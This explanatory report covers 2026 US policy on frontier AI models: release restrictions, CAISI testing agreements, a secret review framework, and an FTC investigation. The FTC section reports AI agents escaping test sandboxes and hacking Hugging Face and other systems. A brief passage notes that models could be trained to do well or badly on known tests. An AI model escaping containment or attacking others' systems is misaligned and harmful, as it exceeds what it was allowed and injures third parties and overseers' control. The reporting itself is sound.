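On 13 June, Sacks had defended the order against Anthropic as a reluctant response to a specific jailbreak. By 29 June, after the request to OpenAI, he was warning against the direction of the policy. Sacks wrote on X that Trump had said a year earlier that the way to win the AI race was to be pro-innovation. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," he added. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported his warning alongside the reactions of investors and technology executives.

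Sacks accused Amodei of alarming Washington about Mythos, but granted that there was "some truth" in the alarm because the model did have advanced cyber capabilities. He worried mainly about time, having estimated in early June that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China. "So really, every month counts", he said, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

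By that estimate, the 13-day preview was 5% to 7% of the American lead. This figure overstates the loss, because OpenAI's researchers could keep using GPT-5.6 and working on its successor while the public waited. Sacks's argument becomes much stronger if every release faces a review of uncertain length and companies start to plan for the longest reviews.

Dean Ball was more concerned with the economics. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he argued that developers have only a few months after a model's release to earn back their costs before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Every week of delay uses up some of that time. He added that nobody is building $100 billion data centres to serve whichever 100 companies the government allows. The investment boom the administration was counting on rests on the assumption that American companies can sell AI to practically the whole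 world.

The second point applies more to lasting restrictions than to a two-week preview, but the first applies even to a short delay. If a model leads the market for three months, a 13-day delay takes up about a seventh of that time, though the developer loses less if its competitors face the same reviews.

Ball also objected to how the government was making decisions. Roytburg and Nolan quote him as saying that the country had operated under an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, with "no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power". Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote a bipartisan bill to regulate AI, made nearly the same complaint in a statement to AP: "No law. No process. No oversight."

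Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, called the restrictions "hugely bearish" for investors, who might value AI companies less if the government can hold back their best products. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, argued that AI had advanced so fast partly because developers kept overtaking one another. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, was open to clear regulation but told Axios that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

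Few people outside the government defended the customer list itself. Those who sympathised with the administration mostly defended the idea behind it. Dan Shipper, chief executive of the AI subscription service Every, thought it "super important" for the government to be involved, as long as it balanced safety with broad access. Transformer argued that private companies should not decide alone how to deploy abilities that matter to national security, but considered the White House's improvised approach a very poor way to prevent that. Mowshowitz harshly criticised the customer-by-customer approvals but was glad that the administration had given up its policy of doing nothing. Asad Ramzanali, a former technology official under Biden, told Axios that the government's efforts to set rules were right in the circumstances, although "we should never have been here".

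The argument about China depends on how capable Chinese models already were. Axios reported that two separate security evaluations found Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. If so, restricting GPT-5.6 kept little from attackers who could use a Chinese model, but the United States also had no lead of six to nine months to protect, at least in hacking. Axios also reported a surge in the use of Chinese open-source models on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. It linked the surge to customers' efforts to cut costs, so this is not evidence that the restrictions drove them away.

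On 16 July, a week after the general release of GPT-5.6, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. It beat both GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 in at least one comparison, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Sacks said that America was "tying itself in knots" over data centres and the approval of new models, and that "This is how you lose the AI race". The June restrictions probably did little to help Moonshot, because they began only weeks before it released a finished model. Kimi K3 is better evidence that the American lead was small. If so, long or frequent delays would be more harmful in future.

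## Pressure on Meta and talk of public stakes in AI companies

Officials had intervened with Anthropic and OpenAI over particular models. They mainly wanted standing agreements with the other large developers that would let CAISI examine each new model before its public release. By June, Meta was the only major American developer without one. That month, Trump also began to talk about the public owning part of the AI companies.

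### The CAISI agreements

CAISI's first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk. Biden was then president, and CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from its parent agency, NIST. The announcement does not describe the changes.

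The agreements are voluntary and let the government evaluate models before and after release and do joint research with the developers. Experts from other agencies may take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which matters because some questions, such as whether a model could help attack a particular military system, may themselves be secret.

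Developers often remove some or all safeguards from the versions of their models they give to CAISI. Otherwise, evaluators might learn only that a model refuses to answer, and not what it could do for someone who got past the refusal. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), for example, omits Claude from several chemistry and biology comparisons because Claude refused too many of the questions. For its own model, Meta could use a variant it had never trained to refuse. An outside evaluator can't easily make such a variant, so it depends on the developer's cooperation.

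By 5 May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. That is about two a month if they all took place after the first agreements. The figure seems to include tests of models already on the market, so it cannot be used to work out how often the government saw a model before the public did. The new agreements would probably also give a small office much more work, since five developers would now be submitting models instead of two.

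Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change from an approach that had put rapid innovation first. This fairly describes the change in the White House's priorities, but the testing continued a Biden-era arrangement with two companies, which the administration extended to three more.

The agreements also did not give CAISI a veto. Its findings were meant to inform the government and encourage developers to improve their products voluntarily. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) noted that officials were not blocking releases, but that their reviews could affect how and when models came out. This happened within two months, when OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 while CAISI ran further tests. Developers with agreements could also still face export controls, as Anthropic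 did with Fable 5.

By 11 May, the Commerce Department had deleted its online announcement of the new agreements, Rozen reported for Reuters. The link led to an error message and later to CAISI's home page. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the deletion. Officials were then arguing over which agency should lead the testing of AI models. The dispute may be related, but nobody has produced evidence of a connection. The press had already covered the agreements widely, so the deletion did not conceal them.

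### The request to Meta

On 23 June the New York Times reported that the administration was pressing Meta to submit its models for review. According to Singh's summary of the story for Reuters, officials had made a confidential request by email, and the newspaper learned of it from four people familiar with the matter.

Meta replied publicly that it shared the administration's goal of American leadership on "robust and secure frontier AI". It said it was working through the details and hoped to "sign the agreement soon". According to Quartz (2026), Commerce Department spokesman Ben Kass confirmed that CAISI talks to companies about voluntary agreements.

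CAISI's agreements are separate from the framework in Trump's June order, though the two overlap and some coverage treated the request as an invitation to join the framework. The agreements came first and concern national security risks in general, not only hacking. Meta could have signed one without ever building a model that the order covered.

The government's interest was probably due in part to a change in Meta's business. The company was known for its Llama models, which anyone could download, so officials could study them after release without Meta's help. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which it kept proprietary. The government needs the company's help to test such a model thoroughly, especially without safeguards.

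Worry about hacking was also growing. The intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had recently warned that AI systems were more capable than ever of launching highly sophisticated cyberattacks, according to TechRadar's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026) suggested reasons Meta might hesitate. Meta is investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, so it has reason to guard its newest designs, and it had recently suffered a breach that put training secrets at risk. It was also unclear how long the government would hold a model and what it could do with the findings. These concerns are reasonable, but they are the outlet's guesses. Meta itself mentioned only details it still had to work out.

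Reports of the pressure on Meta describe emails but no threat of a penalty. However, the emails became public 11 days after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, and The Next Web described the request as the softer end of a spectrum. That seems right, though Meta's incentives were mixed. Cooperating might win it some goodwill in Washington, but the two companies whose models the government restricted that month were the ones that had worked with CAISI the longest. They probably attracted attention because their models were the most capable, not because they had cooperated. Still, Meta could see that signing would not guarantee it an easy release.

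#### Was Meta's model a comparable risk?

Meta released an updated model, Muse Spark 1.1, on 9 July, the day GPT-5.6 reached the general public. The company offered a Muse model to outside developers through an API for the first time.

According to Meta's evaluation report, the company could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1 met its "high risk" threshold for cybersecurity before safeguards. A model meets this threshold if it could contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Muse Spark 1.1 did meet it for chemical and biological risks. Meta judged that its safeguards reduced the remaining risk in both areas to "moderate or lower", and released the model on that basis.

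The test results suggest that Muse Spark 1.1 was much less useful to an attacker than the models that had worried officials. It solved 92.9% of Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, at the first attempt, up from 65.4% for the April version, but it did poorly on harder tasks. It succeeded 0.8% of the time on ExploitGym, compared with 14.8% for GPT-5.5, and 0.5% of the time on CyScenarioBench, compared with 26% for GPT-5.5 and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. The government had left both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on the market, so it would have been hard to justify restricting Muse for its hacking ability.

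This also means Meta's smoother release is not good evidence of favouritism. It would be good evidence if Muse had matched GPT-5.6 and officials had still ignored it.

There was still a case for an independent review. Meta designed or chose the tests, ran them and decided what counted as an acceptable risk. Like any developer, it had an interest in finding that its safeguards worked. In its account of how it approved the release, Meta refers only to its own safety framework, which included an early deployment to a small group of outside users. CAISI could have checked whether the safeguards worked, including on biology, where Meta's own finding was more serious and the June order's hacking benchmark would not have helped.

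#### Did Meta sign?

Neither Meta nor CAISI appears to have announced a signed agreement by early December. This is only weak evidence that Meta refused, because Meta had said publicly that it wanted to sign, and the Commerce Department had removed its own announcement of the previous agreements within a week. Meta did engage with the administration in other ways. Fortune (2026) reported that it sent people to a meeting in Washington on 4 August about the draft testing framework, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that it was among the companies that signed the September accord.

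### A public stake

On 5 June, three days after signing the testing order, Trump told reporters that he had spoken to AI executives about a way to make the American public "rich". He described it as a "partnership" between the companies and the federal government. Datoc (2026) reported in *Trump to meet with AI executives as he explores public stake* that the president planned to meet executives while he explored the idea.

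Trump's claim of talks about public stakes surprised some of the leading AI companies, according to four people familiar with the matter cited in the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*, published on 9 June. Trump may still have raised the idea with one or two executives and then spoken as though he were negotiating with the whole industry. But the companies' surprise suggests that the government and the main developers had no joint plan when he announced the talks.

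The idea was at a much earlier stage than the CAISI agreements, which five companies had signed. Trump's remark to reporters did not commit any company to anything, and he could not have made the idea binding by executive order alone. To buy shares, the government would need money from Congress, and if it took them by force, the Constitution would require it to pay the owners. It could also ask for shares in return for something a company wanted, such as a contract or help with building data centres. That route is quicker, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill might not be free to refuse.

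According to Duball, the main elements of the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September are independent audits and internal controls. The accord did not turn Trump's June remarks into an ownership scheme, though this does not rule out separate talks about one.

#### The case for it

The usual argument for public ownership is that AI may shift income from workers to the owners of AI companies. Trump himself has said that AI will probably kill jobs as well as create a lot of them. Someone who loses a job to AI and owns no shares in these companies loses income without receiving any of the profit. A public fund that held shares and paid everyone a dividend would make up for some of that loss.

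The government already collects a share of corporate profits through taxes. The best argument for also holding a stake is that a fast-growing company may report little or no profit for years while its value rises enormously. A profits tax raises very little during that period, while a shareholder benefits from the growth immediately.

Each person's share of a public stake in AI companies would be large enough to matter to a poor family, but it would not replace a lost salary. Anthropic's last funding round before Trump's remarks valued it at about $900 billion. A 10% stake would have been worth $90 billion, or roughly $265 for each of the country's 340 million people. If the company's value then rose tenfold, each share would be worth about $2,650. Stakes in several companies would add to this, but the government would have to subtract whatever it paid for them.

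#### The conflict of interest

The main objection to public stakes is that the government would own part of the companies it was supposed to oversee. In June 2026 this was a practical concern, because officials were about to decide who could use Fable 5 and which customers could have GPT-5.6. If the government had owned shares in OpenAI but not in Anthropic, every week that Fable stayed offline would have helped a company it had invested in. Even if officials had acted for exactly the reasons they gave, Anthropic would have had good reason to doubt them, and a court would have found it harder to determine their motive.

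The same interest could make officials too lenient. If a government testing body found a serious danger in a model, acting on that finding could reduce the value of the government's own investment. The Fable shutdown a week after Trump's remarks alarmed some foreign customers, and a U.S. government stake would have given them another reason to look elsewhere.

Careful design could solve some of this. An independent fund could hold an equal percentage of every large developer, with no voting rights and no contact with the officials who test models. The government would then gain little by favouring one company over another, but it would still have a reason to protect the existing companies as a group, for example from new competitors or costly safety rules. A tax on the whole industry creates a weaker form of the same incentive, but it does not make the government a part owner of particular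 companies, and Congress could change the rate without having to sell shares.

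## Access lists in July and the unpublished testing framework of August

OpenAI had said that government approval of its customers should not become normal practice. On 17 July, eight days after GPT-5.6's public release, CNBC reported that the administration was now deciding who would get early access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Gold Eagle

OpenAI's Daybreak programme, like Anthropic's Project Glasswing, gave selected organisations early access for security work. According to CNBC's sources, a new government programme called Gold Eagle would require the companies to get Washington's approval for their partners. Quartz describes Gold Eagle as a central body with authority over who gets new models and writes that it put the future of Glasswing and Daybreak in doubt.

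The White House replied that participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this, as Constantin (2026) notes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The law did not require companies to participate, but after the Fable 5 shutdown a company would have hesitated to refuse.

The evidence for Gold Eagle is fairly thin. Both accounts rely on CNBC, which relied on anonymous sources, and they differ on how far the change had gone. Constantin treats government approval as already in force, while Quartz describes the administration as moving towards it. The report is plausible, since officials had approved the first users of GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5 only three weeks earlier. But those decisions each concerned a single model and do not prove that a permanent system existed by mid-July.

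Officials did not explain how they chose partners. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggested that membership of the trusted partner programme might be among the most sought-after in corporate America. A bank with early access can repair its systems before criminals get a similar model, and a cybersecurity company can offer its clients a service its competitors cannot match. Companies left off the list would want to know why they were excluded and how to join.

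### The meeting of 4 August

Agencies had until 1 August to write the testing framework that Trump ordered in June. On 3 August, a White House official said they had met the deadline but did not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The official said the administration was also talking to "many more" companies.

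White House staff went through the document the next day with companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) cites sources who said that a variety of smaller companies also came. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Both accounts may be right, because there was more than one meeting that day.

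Axios reported in September that officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so even the companies that saw it worked largely from memory.

It is not entirely clear what the companies agreed to. Nolan writes that those present accepted the proposed arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the White House announced no agreements. The companies may have accepted the procedure in principle without promising to submit any particular model.

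At the same meeting, officials said the White House would not publish the framework. They also told companies that the White House would hold a public event later in August to promote it, Semafor reported.

### What is in the framework

People familiar with the briefings gave Axios and Nolan an outline of the contents, which leaves a good deal open:

| Subject | What sources described | What remained unclear |
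|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks | What "state-of-the-art" and "national security risk" mean |
| Timing | A government review of up to 30 days, on models as close to release as possible | How a developer starts the process |
| Security | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access | Which employees the limits apply to |
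| Reviewers | Officials from several parts of the administration | Which officials, and who decides if they disagree |
| Trusted partners | Early access to advanced models | Who qualifies, and whether foreign governments can |

Under the June order, only hacking ability counted. The definition that sources described in August could also count help with biological weapons as a national security risk, but unlike the order's, it leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. It is unclear how this definition fits with the order's classified threshold. One source told Axios in September that the government was in effect telling companies they would know a frontier model when they made one.

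That may be good enough for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose best models obviously qualify. It is much less useful to a developer a few months behind them that has to plan a launch. The June order let such a developer ask whether its model was covered, but people involved told Axios in September that they still did not know how to approach the government or who would review their models.

Reviewing nearly finished models lets officials test the same guardrails that the public will face. But the developer then learns about a serious problem just as it is ready to sell the product. Fixing the problem means an expensive delay, so the developer has a strong incentive to dispute the finding.

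The limits on employees are the most puzzling provision. Nolan takes them to mean that a developer's own staff could not freely use a model while the government reviewed it. This would be a significant safeguard, because companies often use models internally for weeks or months before release, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped break into another company's systems that summer. But the limits may apply to government employees instead. The June order called for rules on confidentiality and insider threats whenever the government holds a company's model, and a developer would demand access logs and secure storage before handing one over. The second reading seems more likely, although the sources' wording allows either.

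The framework also has no process for companies to tell the public about incidents their models cause before release. Axios noted that Congress had not passed a law on this either, whereas the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

### Open models and China

The framework expressly does not restrict open models once developers have released them. This leaves out the Chinese models that worried Washington most, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy as saying that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for those models. American developers take part because they want to stay on good terms with the government, a source said, and Chinese developers have no such motive. The administration has stronger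 tools for Chinese models, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List, which it could use to cut off American access to them.

Hoefer's point does not explain why American open models are exempt. A review before release would be especially valuable for these because, unlike closed models, they cannot be withdrawn once people have downloaded them. Officials may have been reluctant to slow the American companies best placed to compete with Moonshot. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, thought the exemption might instead give Chinese open-model companies a "boost". The administration was considering a change, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*.

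### The reasons for secrecy

The June order classified the hacking test but not the framework, and Axios reported that policymakers had expected to see the details. A White House official replied that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" an unclassified document to everyone. When Semafor asked why the framework was unpublished, the White House gave no reasons. The Daily Signal reported that defenders of the decision cited national security and said the framework was still evolving.

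National security is a good reason to keep the test secret. If developers knew the tasks, they could train a model to do well or badly on them, and attackers might get ideas from them. There is also a case for withholding how the government stores companies' models, since those details would help a thief. Neither reason justifies hiding the basic procedure, such as how to submit a model, who reviews it and how a company becomes a trusted partner. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the test, but said there was "no good reason to hide how the program works".

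The argument that the document will change is weaker. Agencies regularly publish drafts and revise them, and companies need to know about changes to a procedure at least as much as they need the original.

### Who objected

People in the industry told Semafor that the secrecy might keep companies outside the meetings from volunteering for a review they knew almost nothing about. If so, the framework would miss some of the developers whose safeguards the government knew least about.

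Nolan reports that some smaller developers and makers of open models also feared customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Companies working on open models did not know whether they could submit one. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, also complains about the leading companies' head start, and reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework's text.

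The exemption could also help smaller companies, as Nolan notes, because they can release open models without waiting for a review. Which effect is larger probably depends on the customer. A bank or a defence contractor may care a great deal about official approval, while a start-up looking for a cheap model is unlikely to. Publishing the rules would let other developers prepare for a review on equal terms, but it would not entirely remove the large companies' advantage, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already helped edit the rules.

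Five Democratic senators sent the administration a letter before the meeting on 4 August. Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, reports that Kirsten Gillibrand wrote it and that Chris Coons, Mark Kelly, Adam Schiff and Mark Warner also signed. They criticised the "unpredictable approach" that officials had taken in June with Anthropic and OpenAI, and asked:

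- by what standards officials judged a model to be a national security risk;
- which agencies made the decision;
- what legal authority the export-control orders had;
- what a company could do if it disagreed;
- how officials would avoid cutting off allies, critical infrastructure and foreign employees who posed no real risk.

A published framework could have answered the first two questions for future models, and perhaps the fourth. The other two concern export controls, which the framework does not cover and the Commerce Department could still use.

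The senators also argued that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that price and the freedom to adapt open models mattered more. The food delivery company DoorDash, for example, planned to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and move routine analysis to much cheaper Chinese models. Bresnick agreed that the administration's "helter-skelter approach" made things worse, but said Beijing could also be unpredictable and might stop foreigners from using its best models.

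Other critics, from both sides of the debate about regulation, objected to secret rules on principle. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, wrote that a rulebook meant to protect the public "doesn't work" if only technology companies have read it. Adam Thierer of R Street, who generally opposes such rules, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more burdensome than anything Biden had done. Representative Lori Trahan wanted AI to be overseen by a civilian agency whose work the public could question.

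Thierer's description goes beyond the available evidence. A licence is mandatory, and no source says that the framework requires one. But his concern is reasonable, since officials had restricted GPT-5.6 without formal power to do so. Publishing the framework would at least let outsiders see whether the government had limited its own discretion.

### Can anyone check the results?

Secret rules also make it harder to judge claims that a model is safe. If a developer announced that federal reviewers had found no serious problems, outsiders would not know which dangers the reviewers had looked for, how capable a model had to be to fail, or how long the review had taken. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, added that the leaked contents did not seem to address many of the main concerns about AI safety.

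CAISI had been one source of public information about models. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in June that the White House had issued a directive weakening CAISI. It still tested GPT-5.6 later that month, so it had not lost its role completely. But if the government does more of its reviewing in classified settings, CAISI will have less to publish.

On 9 October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed two changes that would leave the test itself classified. The director of the NSA helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, and with no outside check, nobody with the right expertise can catch a mistake. The first change would have the Pentagon appoint independent assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering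 Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and staff who work on AI and computer security. Agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services.

Under the second change, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A regional electricity company could then see whether it qualified, and outsiders could ask why officials had chosen one company over another.

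The second proposal is easier to carry out because such criteria need not reveal anything about the test. The first would take more time and money, and it would make the assessors more independent of AI companies than of the government. The research centres do not rely on developers' money, but the ones the federation names hold contracts with the Pentagon, which also contains the NSA. They could still correct technical errors, but it is harder to say whether they would resist a politically motivated decision about a company such as Anthropic.

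### Attempts to obtain the text

The White House had not released the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request federal records.

The government soon handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, was astonished by the speed of the response but wrote that the framework had come out only "very partly". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later refused to produce key documents, despite its September agreement with the group. The full text had apparently not become public by early December, so almost everything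 known about the framework still comes from people describing it to reporters.

### Releases since August

Some companies were sharing models before the framework was ready. On 21 July, Google said it had given the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, Forlini reports.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first obvious candidate for the new procedure. In early August, OpenAI slowed the model's development because it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the company's top rating for hacking ability. It later confirmed that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a complete attack that ran commands on the computer. GPT-5.6 Sol had not managed this in earlier tests.

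A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* attributes the delay to the company's own safety policy and does not mention a federal review. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company released Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, and planned to offer it to paying ChatGPT users within days.

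Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that the government was among the first testers with full access to Astra's hacking abilities, along with companies that protect critical infrastructure. The government may have wanted the model to defend its own networks, so its access does not show that officials reviewed Astra under the framework. The release came 27 days after Axios reported the delay, which was long enough for most of a 30-day review, but the timing may be a coincidence. OpenAI declined to name the other testers, so outsiders could not tell whether officials had approved the list as they had for GPT-5.6.

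OpenAI's own policy seems to have had the more visible effect. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the company decided in late September not to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety. OpenAI presented this as its own choice, as it had with the delay to GPT-6 Astra.

Reporting on the framework does not establish whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4 were reviewed under it. All three are natural candidates because they are closed models from companies that commented on the draft. But unless a developer or the government discloses a review, the public cannot tell whether officials examined a model for 30 days or never saw it.

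## The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. It was examining whether the companies had broken existing consumer-protection law, whereas the government's earlier interventions had mostly concerned who could use a new model.

The New York Post was the first to report the investigation, a day after Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls. *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, calls the investigation the first official US regulatory action on rogue AI agents.

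### The incidents of summer 2026

An AI agent is a model that uses other software to carry out a task in many steps on its own. Developers test how well their agents can hack on practice targets inside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the agents away from everyone else's computers. Some agents got out of their sandboxes that summer.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox and compromised part of the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). Anthropic also reported that agents had left a test environment and carried out cyberattacks, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

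Axios reported on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of potential security incidents. The full extent of the problem is unclear, since the incidents were unconfirmed and many may have been harmless. But the companies had not told the public about some of them, which matters to the FTC because it polices what companies tell their customers.

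The FTC has not said which incidents it is examining. It has demanded documents on security incidents in general, and no account of the demands mentions a particular one. An FTC official told Reuters that the Hugging Face attack had made the matter more urgent. No FTC official is known to have linked any other incident to the investigation.

### When the investigation began

Early reports disagreed about when the investigation began. CBS News wrote that the FTC had opened it "this summer". Capelouto and Gold (2026) wrote in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that it began "earlier this year", before the OpenAI incident. Walker wrote that it had been under way "for weeks", but also that it predated OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July. Raw Story's *Trump admin quietly opens broad probe after handshake 'self-regulation' deal* (2026) described the investigation as if it had just begun, days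 after Trump had praised the industry for policing itself.

All of these accounts except Raw Story's are compatible. If the investigation began in summer but before 21 July, it must have started in June or the first three weeks of July. By 30 September it had been running for at least ten weeks, so "for weeks" is accurate but an understatement. Raw Story seems to have confused the day the news came out with the day the investigation began.

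The investigation probably began in early summer, but that date comes from what FTC officials told reporters, not from a published document. The official who spoke to Reuters made a weaker claim, that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had concerns about the companies before the Hugging Face attack. He could have had those concerns for some time before opening an investigation. The agency also has a reason to prefer an early date, because it makes the investigation look less like a reaction to headlines.

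### The subpoenas and the demands for testimony

On 14 October, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI each a civil investigative demand, a form of subpoena. The demands ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas the next day, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

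On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said individuals at other AI companies had received such demands too, but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). OpenAI was still the only other company known to have received a demand for documents, though the agency said more organisations would get them later.

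One of these may be METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Capelouto and Gold describe METR as a subject of the investigation, but Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), relaying CBS News, says only that the FTC planned to request information from it. The FTC can demand records from people it does not suspect of wrongdoing, and an outside evaluator may simply have useful evidence about the companies.

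The FTC does not appear to have filed a complaint, reached a settlement or closed the case by early December. Investigations of this kind often take more than a year, so little can be inferred from the lack of news.

### What counts as unfair or deceptive

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in almost every industry. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh the injury.

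The act does not require a company to publish a privacy policy, but the FTC can punish a company for breaking the one it has. In 2021, for example, the photo app Everalbum settled charges that it had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but had kept them.

A safety promise can work the same way. Suppose a developer tells business customers that it tests its agents only on computers with no internet connection. If an agent then reaches another company's systems over the internet during a test, the statement was false, and the FTC would have to show that it mattered to the customers. This may explain why the October demands cover both marketing materials and incident records, which investigators can compare.

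Vague statements are much harder for the FTC to use against a company than specific commitments about how it tests its models or when it will withhold one. OpenAI, for example, responded to the subpoenas by saying that "safety remains a top priority", which would be hard to prove false. Developers therefore have an awkward incentive to say little, because publishing detailed safety policies and reporting their own failures gives the FTC more material to use against them.

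Eight states made a similar argument on the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, when they sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Their complaint concerns what ChatGPT does in conversation, not escaped agents.

A deception case over the attack on Hugging Face would be hard to bring because Hugging Face was not relying on OpenAI's promises as a customer. An unfairness case fits better, since Hugging Face and its users could hardly have avoided an attack by agents they had never agreed to deal with. The FTC would still need evidence of substantial injury to consumers, and OpenAI's disclosure that its models had compromised another company's systems does not show how much harm consumers suffered.

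Ferguson has argued for a strict reading of this requirement. In 2024, as an ordinary commissioner, he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. He argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial, unavoidable injury, as Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. Ferguson also warned that punishing the maker of a general-purpose tool because others might misuse it would stretch the agency's authority and discourage innovation.

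Ferguson suggested in September that developers should be liable when they instruct agents in security tests that end in real hacks. He argued that the people behind a "rogue" AI are accountable, not the tool, according to *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (Bolt, 2026). This is less of a reversal of his position in the Rytr case than it looks, because Rytr's customers would have written the fake reviews, whereas OpenAI was running the agents itself when they attacked Hugging Face. His reasoning in the Rytr case would be a bigger obstacle if the FTC tried to punish a developer for what criminals did with its model.

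### What the FTC can demand and what it can win

A civil investigative demand lets the FTC require documents, written answers and sworn testimony before filing a lawsuit. A company can ask the commission to narrow or withdraw the demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

The FTC used a different power in September 2025, when it ordered seven companies to explain how their chatbots affect children. The companies included OpenAI, Meta and xAI, but not Anthropic. Such orders let the agency study an industry without pursuing a specific enforcement action (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). By contrast, the FTC uses the 2026 demands to gather evidence for possible litigation.

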